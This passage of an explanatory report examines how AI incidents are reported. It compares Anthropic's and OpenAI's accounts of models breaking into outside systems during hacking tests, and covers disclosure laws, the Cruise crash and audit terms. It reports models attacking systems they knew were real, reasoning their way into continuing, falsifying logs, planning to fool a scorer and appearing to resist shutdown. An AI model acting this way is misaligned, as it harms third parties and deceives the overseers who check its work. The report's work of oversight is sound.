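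The larger search is better, but it shouldn't be used to calculate a rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is one in about 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is one in about 69 million. The second figure is nearly 3,000 times lower because the total includes logs from many tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, not because the incidents became that much rarer in six weeks. The right denominator is the number of hacking tests in which the internet connection was open, which Anthropic didn't give in either report.

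Finding all four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search would have found any others. A search that catches half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and staff already knew what these four looked like. The total also excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately.

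#### The explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a test. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Several facts in the same report fit this explanation badly. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs. It recognised in all four that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and called this "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, and its harmful software ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model did stop, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into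 one company's application.

Anthropic ended the report by listing ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It noted that it had found the incidents through its own review, that the failure was mainly operational, and that its most recent model had stopped. The list left out Opus 4.7's decision to continue and Mythos 5's change of mind, so someone who read only the ending would have seen only the reassuring evidence. Anthropic did mention in the introduction that an older model continued, and it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

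The September assessment reversed much of this. Anthropic identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It also wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

The new conclusion came partly from experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had seen during its incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to admit that they might be real, but did not significantly change its actions. It usually stopped when told outright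 that they were real.

Another experiment undermined the most hopeful finding from July, that the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped. Researchers restarted the model from that point, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic notes that the model might have stopped later in the other replays.

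Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one trained without certain exercises in respecting limits, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now thinks removing those exercises was a mistake that probably made the model less well aligned.

The September assessment had errors too. The next day Anthropic corrected the time the harmful software had stayed online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one. Both errors had made the incidents look worse, so they were probably honest mistakes.

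Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an external investigation. It runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for earlier warning signs, which it could not do at OpenAI.

### Four explanations for a gap

A reader can classify most gaps in an incident report by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first "yes":

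1. **Was the fact still unknown to the organisation when it published?** If so, the gap is early uncertainty. A careful author will have described the account as provisional and will correct it later.
2. **Does the report include the fact but give a conclusion or headline that is more reassuring than the fact allows?** This is spin.
3. **Is there a good reason to withhold this particular fact?** If so, the gap is legitimate confidentiality. The author should say that something is missing and give a less specific version if possible, such as the kind of company affected instead of its name.

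If the answer to all three is no, the gap is an omission. An omission is selective reporting only if the developer left the fact out because it was unwelcome, which outsiders can seldom prove.

For the first question, an organisation counts as knowing a fact if its staff had recorded it somewhere the report's writers could have looked. Otherwise a company could avoid blame by not asking its own security team. If outsiders cannot tell what the staff had noticed, the answer should be "unclear".

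| Gap | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: the alert of 27 June and the compromise found on 5 July | Omission | Security staff had investigated both |
| OpenAI, July: agents' messages in May | Unclear | One team had seen them, but the authors may not have known |
| OpenAI, July: the claim to have discovered the activity internally | Spin | The activity it discovered was on its own systems |
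| OpenAI, August: the breach as a "rare and unexpected" combination of events | Spin | The same report describes similar behaviour in May and June |
| OpenAI, August: the motive | Unclear | OpenAI may disagree with METR's evidence, but does not discuss it |
| OpenAI, August: the number of agents | Omission | METR published it the same day, so it was not secret |
| OpenAI, August: the prompt | Omission | OpenAI gave no reason, though METR summarised the instructions |
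| OpenAI, August: the name of the storage service | Confidentiality | OpenAI described its role and the effect on it |
| METR: how OpenAI trained the main model | Partly confidentiality | METR marked the redaction, but training may help explain the behaviour |
| Anthropic, July: the fourth incident | Early uncertainty | The search had missed it |
| Anthropic, July: mainly an operational failure | Spin | Facts in the same report pointed to misalignment too |
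| Anthropic, July: the deleted account | Unclear | The transcript recorded it, but staff may not have noticed |
| Anthropic, July: the names of the victims | Confidentiality | Readers can judge the incidents without them |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, because an organisation can be excused for leaving something out before it has had a reasonable chance to check. OpenAI published its first post a day after connecting its models to the breach, so it may not have had time to look back as far as June. That excuse is weaker for the updates of 28 and 29 July. By then the company had had a week to read its alerts and was confident enough to reassure readers about its upcoming models.

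Anthropic did not need experiments to see that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real system four times and continued. Its July conclusion could also reflect early uncertainty, since the experiments that overturned it came later, but that uncertainty was a reason to give no firm explanation rather than the more comfortable one. The spin did limited damage because Anthropic had published the facts readers needed to dispute it.

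Readers have no such remedy for an omission. The most important omission remaining in OpenAI's report is the reason responders decided on 27 June that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Publishing the responders' reasoning would not help an attacker. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether one team misjudged an unfamiliar alert or OpenAI routinely let tests continue after agents broke the rules.

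## Incidents that never reach a public report

Readers cannot compare accounts of an incident that nobody has made public. Victims or journalists reveal some incidents, and developers announce others. No general law in the US or the EU requires a developer to tell the public that its model has caused harm.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges come closest to having such a duty. They must tell investors about anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often publicly known AI incidents appear in these companies' filings.

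Chincholikar and Chawla started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports, and fixed their method before the final analysis. Of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307. They then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events for the 12 months after the incident.

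| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Many of the general warnings were only loosely relevant. Just 84 of the 278 mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved.

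Most of the seven incidents with a more specific disclosure had large costs or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure.

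The 1.3% does not measure the share of incidents that companies admitted. All 307 incidents were already public, many were probably too small to matter to investors, and Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases, company websites or calls with investors. The researchers do not suggest that any company broke the law. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 21 companies because they were privately owned. The database also cannot include incidents that nobody outside a company heard about.

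The search may also have missed some disclosures. To check, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents without a specific disclosure and found no missed disclosures. They put the miss rate at no more than about 7%. But half of the 40 came from the 22 incidents with nothing related in the filings. The other 20 came from incidents with a general warning, and finding no misses among them is compatible with a miss rate of about 14% for that group, or 39 incidents. Even then, 85% of the 307 incidents would have no specific disclosure.

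*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied a more generous test to a larger set of 1,901 incidents. It divided risks into 24 types and checked whether the company's filings mentioned the relevant type, either before the incident or in the next regular filing. For half of the incidents, the filings did not mention it at either point. Filings covered the relevant type for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla's figure is similar, but the two studies overlap because both used the AI Incident Database.

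Securities filings can serve as a second record of a failure that cost the company money, but they are unlikely to document harm that fell only on other people.

### Which incidents state laws count

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article by two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, note that all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. It has to be one of the following:

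- **Interference with a model's weights:** somebody gains unauthorised access to the numbers that determine how the model behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
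- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The table compares the reporting rules in California and New York. Its sources are the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The information on California's penalty comes from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

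| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
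| What the public receives | Anonymised, combined figures each year from 2027 | Anonymised, combined figures each year from 2028 |

Both states require little detail. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Anthropic's September assessment, which overturned several findings from July, would have been optional under these rules.

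Both laws also exempt the reports from public-records requests. Even if a developer reports a critical safety incident in full and on time, the public might learn only that the year's total has increased by one.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

Nobody died or was physically injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The breach could therefore qualify only as deception. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena thought each part of the definition of deception was open to dispute.

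The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI. METR's August findings about the falsified records and the plan to fool the scorer greatly strengthened the evidence that they had.

The breach also happened during a test, but SB 53's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

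The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach was far from causing mass injury. But a joint attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company is arguably the kind of warning the law was meant to capture. The definition gives no way to decide how much extra risk is enough.

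Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports 16 days later, so there was not yet any public evidence of falsified records. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is a fair description of the law, but it does not explain which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

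The decision also illustrates a circular requirement that Arnold and Llerena criticise. Authorities need details to judge whether an incident is reportable, but the law gives them those details only if the incident is reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the breach.

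### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that harm must already have occurred in every case, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. They also doubt that developers can apply some of the criteria. For example, a developer would have to work out which laws protect fundamental rights and what a breach of each would look like in its own data.

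Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which seems to describe what happened to Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities, though this does not establish that it had to.

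It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market and excludes research, testing and development before that point, so it probably doesn't cover a model that never leaves the company. A model that misbehaves in testing and later goes on sale is a harder case, because the Commission's guidance treats development as part of a model's life cycle. This gap is substantial, since one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The American state laws are clearer because their reporting forms specifically cover internal use.

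The EU does not require reportable incidents to be made public. According to GovAI, the EU also does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

The public has learnt about recent incidents from developers' announcements, breached companies, independent researchers and government testers. These sources reveal only part of what happened, and a company's silence is weak evidence that it had nothing to disclose.

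Anthropic did not know about its models' intrusions until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records. When OpenAI made its announcement, KQED warned that the lack of similar disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had no incidents. Meta disclosed a breakout within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

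A long report on one incident can also leave out another. Mission Local describes a Reuters investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking, and its August report had acknowledged only that some agents reached the internet in May. Either the company knew about the hijacking when it wrote the report and left it out, or its search missed an attack on an outsider in a period it was already investigating.

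Developers' internal counts are much larger than their lists of published incidents, but the difference does not show how much they conceal, because the counts and the lists cover different things. Anthropic's monitor blocked about 21,000 decisions in August, including false alarms and actions that could not have done much damage. The four incidents in the company's September assessment are confirmed intrusions from several months of records.

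The two figures are also in different units. The Hugging Face breach involved about 700 agents and more than 17,000 recorded events, but everyone counts it as one incident. A company that opens a separate investigation for every alert could have thousands of investigations but only a few incidents. But a short published list does not show that the remaining alerts were harmless. To compare the two figures, readers would need to know how many alerts staff examined, how many they confirmed, and how many of the confirmed cases affected somebody outside the company.

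### The Cruise report

A legal duty to report an incident does not guarantee a complete report, as a crash involving Cruise showed. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash. The company sent its first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration the next day. Staff already knew about the dragging by then, but the report left it out and so could have described a much less serious crash.

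The omission came to light through video from the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it footage ending when the car first stopped, and that it had learnt about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but poor internet connections had interfered, and that the staff had not pointed out the dragging themselves.

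The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the state's Public Utilities Commission and agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from the federal safety agency. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing permission to operate was a much stronger penalty than these payments. The settlement and fines total about $2.1 million, less than 1% of the $478 million that General Motors reported for restructuring Cruise.

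Regulators could prove the omission because the video existed and they eventually obtained it. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the log of its reasoning and actions, which outsiders can see only if the developer lets them. OpenAI's agents had also falsified parts of their logs. GovAI therefore recommends that governments specify which data developers must keep and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents.

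### Whether to require more reports

GovAI wants laws to cover dangerous events that have not yet done harm, as do Arnold and Llerena. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents.

The best argument for including near misses is that they can warn of something worse. OpenAI's alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. With a 72-hour reporting deadline for such events, OpenAI would have had to tell regulators by 30 June. California's 15-day limit would have allowed it to wait until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. The shorter deadline would have given regulators a chance to act before the breach, though they might not have understood the warning or acted on it.

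OpenAI now supports a broader law, although it opposed an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers should monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might well exclude the June warning, which came when the agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems and had not yet attacked anyone else.

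Harms that build up gradually are harder to fit into a reporting law. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, a chatbot that produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images of people per hour at its peak. A rule applied to each image separately may never require a report. To address a similar problem, EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

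#### Too many reports

One objection to wider reporting duties is that minor reports would overwhelm regulators, which could happen if "near miss" is defined loosely. If every decision that Anthropic's monitor blocks counted as a near miss, the company alone would file about 250,000 reports a year at August's rate. Device makers already send American regulators more than a million reports a year, and many arrive late or with missing dates.

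Gomez and colleagues found another version of this problem when they tested their own criteria, which are broader than current law, on ten incidents. Some harms occur continuously. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental health crisis, though many of them would probably have been unwell anyway. A rule requiring an urgent report whenever such cases occurred would apply permanently and give regulators no new information. Gomez and colleagues suggest regular monitoring instead, with an urgent report only if the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally.

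The same approach would work for blocked decisions. Developers could send totals every few months and save individual reports for a short list of serious events, such as a model escaping from its test environment or entering an outside system. Few escapes are publicly known, so reporting each one would not overwhelm anyone. If thousands more have occurred, regulators have even more reason to know about them. In *Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort incident information as one of the main decisions California faces in applying its law.

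*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower change for listed companies. The US securities regulator would define which AI incidents are important to investors, including systematic model failures and errors that require widespread corrections for customers. This would make it harder for a company to hide a costly failure behind a general warning, but it would do little for people whose injuries never cost the company money.

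#### Discouraging the search for incidents

The more serious objection is that companies may stop looking for incidents if finding one creates a legal duty and bad publicity. Anthropic's search is an example of what could be lost. The company's first attempt missed an incident, and nobody outside would have known if it had stopped there.

Current laws do not deal well with this. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for a developer that doesn't look. New York's version is better, because a company with enough facts to suspect an incident cannot gain time by putting off a formal conclusion, but the deadline still doesn't start until the company has those facts.

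Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment or none. They would also let companies submit some information in anonymised or combined form. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. Aviation authorities already investigate near misses under rules meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

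If a safe harbour is too generous, a company could use a prompt report to escape responsibility for carelessness. It should protect the act of reporting but not excuse the conduct that caused the incident or a misleading account of it. Cruise would not have qualified, because its report, though prompt, left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Wider reporting duties are worth having if they come with a requirement to monitor for incidents. Without that requirement, a company that does little monitoring can truthfully say it has found nothing to report.

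## Writing or commissioning a report that covers harms

The methods described so far help readers recover what an evaluation left out. The people who write or pay for an evaluation can save readers that work, but only if they start before the programme begins.

### Predicting the harms

The evaluators of the Young People's Development Programme had not worked out in advance how it might do harm, so they had no figures to test their explanations for the higher pregnancy rate. The evaluation's leader later helped devise a way to avoid this problem. Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014), in *'Dark logic'*, suggest that evaluators who draw a logic model of a programme's benefits should also draw a "dark logic model" showing how the same activities could lead to harm.

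Evaluators can get ideas about possible harms in three ways. They can think through how staff and participants will respond to the programme's rules, targets and funding. They can compare the programme with similar ones, ideally including some that worked and some that did harm. They can also ask people who know the work, such as the managers who will run the programme.

For the youth programme, this reasoning gives the chain below. The right-hand column adds examples of what evaluators could have recorded to test each link.

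| Link | What to record |
|---|---|
| The government sets targets for recruiting and keeping participants, and pays less attention to how closely projects follow the model | Each project's targets, and how worried its managers are about them |
| Projects fill their places with pupils whose schools send them during lessons | How many attend in school time, and who decided that they should |
| These pupils miss ordinary schooling and feel that adults have labelled them as troublemakers | Lessons missed, and how pupils think their teachers see them |
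| They drift away from school and towards friends who take more risks | Truancy and friendships |
| More of them have sex early and become pregnant | Sexual activity and pregnancies |

Qualitative research later found that projects had recruited pupils in this way. The proposed links between this recruitment and pregnancy are hypotheses, though Papaioannou and colleagues cite some support for the one about labelling. At four schools in south Wales, researchers interviewed 12- to 14-year-olds who had taken a course on social and emotional skills. Some thought that teachers "hated them more" for choosing them.

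Bonell and colleagues knew the outcome when they built their example, so it may make the method look more powerful than it is. They did not test whether evaluators who use the method predict more of the harms that occur. But drawing the chain takes little effort, and it makes a bad result more useful. If pregnancies had risen only at projects that took pupils out of lessons, the government could have ended that practice and kept the rest of the programme.

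Bonell and colleagues read 43 protocols for studies paid for by the main British funder of public health evaluations. Fourteen did not mention harm, and 17 covered only the possibility that the programme would worsen an outcome it aimed to improve. Twelve included plans to look for other harms, and only one included a plan to study how harm came about.

AI developers could do the same before a test. A developer who had asked what a model would do if the network isolation failed during a hacking test would have had a reason to log every outside connection.

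### Choosing what to ask

The 2024 recommendations by Papaioannou and colleagues use dark logic to find possible harms, then explain how to record them. They define a harm as something the programme or the research plausibly caused and that concerns a participant or another relevant person. This definition covers events a medical form would miss, such as a teenager running away during a trial of family therapy.

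Their main example is an imaginary trial for people over 65 who drink too much. One group gives up alcohol for a month and attends a workshop run by family doctors, while the other gets tips on cutting down. The team predicts that some people will end up drinking more, replace alcohol with another bad habit, or feel ashamed if they fail.

The trial's main questionnaire already measures drinking, so the team can detect the first of these harms if somebody checks whether drinking got worse. To find new bad habits, the team asks participants directly about unhealthy eating, smoking and online gaming, and how much any change worried them. Patient representatives advise that a direct question about shame might be difficult, so the team uses interviews and an open question about whether anything in the study caused concern.

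Direct questions can produce a rate for each group, but they miss harms nobody thought to name, and naming a harm may prompt some people to report it. People answering open questions forget things, hide what embarrasses them, or fail to connect a problem with the programme. Junqueira and colleagues therefore advise caution when using volunteered reports to calculate differences in risk. A sensible compromise is to ask directly about harms that are plausible, important and easy to name, and add at least one open question for the rest.

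The rate of harm can vary greatly with the type of study. Papaioannou and colleagues cite a review of 83 meditation studies, in which adverse events affected 3.7% of participants in experiments and 33.2% in observational studies. The studies probably differed in both whom they included and how they looked for harm, so either figure is hard to interpret without a description of the methods.

Testing an AI model for a named behaviour is like asking a direct question, and searching ordinary transcripts for anything odd is like asking an open one. Developers need both, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently, while a search depends on what the searcher considers odd.

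Participants and the comparison group should also have equal opportunities to report problems. If staff see participants every week but contact the comparison group twice a year, they will hear about more problems among participants even if the programme is harmless.

### Turning CONSORT Harms into items for AI reports

CONSORT Harms 2022 applies to randomised trials, but much of it can also be used for AI developers' documents. It modifies 13 items of the main CONSORT checklist and adds three. Authors should now explain how they found harms they had not planned to measure, give a reason for each outcome they leave out, and report a zero where they looked for a harm and found none. The table lists the most useful items, adapted for AI developers.

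| What trial authors should report | In a system card | In an incident report |
|---|---|---|
| How and when they looked for harms | The tests, monitoring and user reports behind each finding, with dates and model versions | What raised the alarm, which logs staff searched, and which activity nobody had logged |
| Who judged the harms, and whether they knew which treatment each person had received | Who or what graded the answers, and whether the graders knew which model had written them | Who decided on the cause, and which other explanations they tested |
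| The denominator for each result | The number of runs in which the harm could have happened | The number of runs, agents and outside organisations involved |
| Whom they excluded, and why | Runs that staff discarded, repeated or never graded | Models, dates and systems outside the search |
| Outcomes they omitted, and where to find the data | Planned tests that staff dropped or left out | Questions that the investigators did not examine |
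| Zero counts | "None in 4,000 runs" | "No access to customer data", with the records that support this |

A study can miss harms if it checks for them at the wrong time. Junqueira and colleagues give the example of a blood disorder that appears five to 14 days after a patient starts the drug heparin. One trial checked for it only during the first five days after surgery. Similarly, an hour-long test cannot show how an AI agent behaves after a week of work.

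Exclusions can happen before the official count begins. Some drug trials have a "run-in" period, in which everyone takes the drug and the investigators drop those who react badly. Researchers examined 25 trials with some kind of run-in and found that about nine in ten described it incompletely. A developer does much the same if it repairs a test after each bad run and counts only the later runs.

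Authors should avoid rules such as listing only harms that affect at least 5% of people. Junqueira and colleagues recommend summarising harms in the main text and listing every harm in a supplement. The most important harms should also appear in the opening summary, because many people read nothing else.

Judgements about cause need the most explanation. Investigators should still report an event if they decide that the treatment did not cause it. Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science blog that its researchers judge why a model misbehaved by considering what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done and what it wrote in its reasoning, which they treat cautiously. They also check whether the behaviour differs in similar runs or when the situation changes.

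Such checks can overturn an alarming explanation as well as a comforting one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that appeared to resist shutdown while working on maths problems. The apparent resistance disappeared when researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority.

Comparing groups is the hardest part of CONSORT Harms to adapt, because a system card rarely has a control group. The best available substitute may be the previous model, or people doing the same task without AI. The STREAM checklist has more detailed reporting criteria for tests of dangerous knowledge.

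### Terms for outside reviewers

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. These outsiders would determine what the agents did, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they might have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's fix would address it.

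*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader, regular audits of a developer's safety and security as a whole. Auditors would choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. OpenAI did not give METR and Redwood that freedom when it set the dates for their investigation.

METR says investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a charity, the equivalent is reading the original forms and talking privately with staff and participants.

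Access to staff is of little use to reviewers if the company controls the conversations. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects. Staff may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A contract should specify what staff may tell reviewers and protect those who share it.

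METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts first. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, compared with the six days METR and Redwood had there in the summer.

Payment is harder to settle. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that reviewers working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's first choice for this role, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the review directly. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund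 independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund instead. This would make each reviewer less dependent on one company's money, though the industry would still be paying.

Reviewers also need the right to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

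Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and model design details. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but reviewers at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels still need permission to publish. It is unclear how much will be disclosed in practice under the new terms. Anthropic made its heavy redactions in November, after this agreement, although METR had begun the work before it.

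Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms for redactions, which are a useful model even though Apollo's access is narrower. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, and will list the questions it could not assess. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns only from employees, but it can say when OpenAI refuses.

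Some material should stay private, although the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default. In its summary of that guidance, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives datasets on weapons and cyberattacks as examples of what evaluators may withhold.

Even a reviewer with good terms has to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

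### Evidence that such rules work

The 2004 CONSORT checklist for harms improved reporting only slightly, and half of its items still had compliance of 50% or less. More than 500 medical journals endorse the main CONSORT statement, but only a small fraction endorse extensions such as this one. Some items also combined several requirements, which made them harder to satisfy. The 2022 version moves the harms items into the main checklist, where authors and editors are more likely to see them, but Junqueira and colleagues did not test whether this improves reporting.

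Official expectations can also go unmet. The Health Research Authority, which approves research in England's National Health Service, expects protocols to list foreseeable harms, but Papaioannou and colleagues report that only 15% of protocols for behaviour-change trials do so.

These figures show that many researchers ignore the rules, but the figures provide little evidence of how well the rules work when researchers follow them. A funder can do more than recommend a checklist. For example, it can withhold the final payment until the report either gives a result for every harm in the plan or explains why one is missing.

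From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Cost, legal exposure and box-ticking

Recording every bad event can waste a lot of staff time. Papaioannou and colleagues recommend concentrating on harms that are serious and plausibly linked to the programme. Hospital admissions are common among older people, so a team might not record them as harms if the programme is unlikely to cause them. In a trial of therapy for children, admissions are rare and worrying enough to record every time.

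A team is not reporting selectively if it decides which harms to record before it has any results and publishes what it excluded, though this may seem to conflict with the advice from Junqueira and colleagues to report every harm. The team may still miss a harm, so an oversight committee should approve the list of harms to record and revise it if unexpected problems appear.

Outside reviews of AI developers cost more. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months to pay for its work. That is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for companies that Reuters reports are seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

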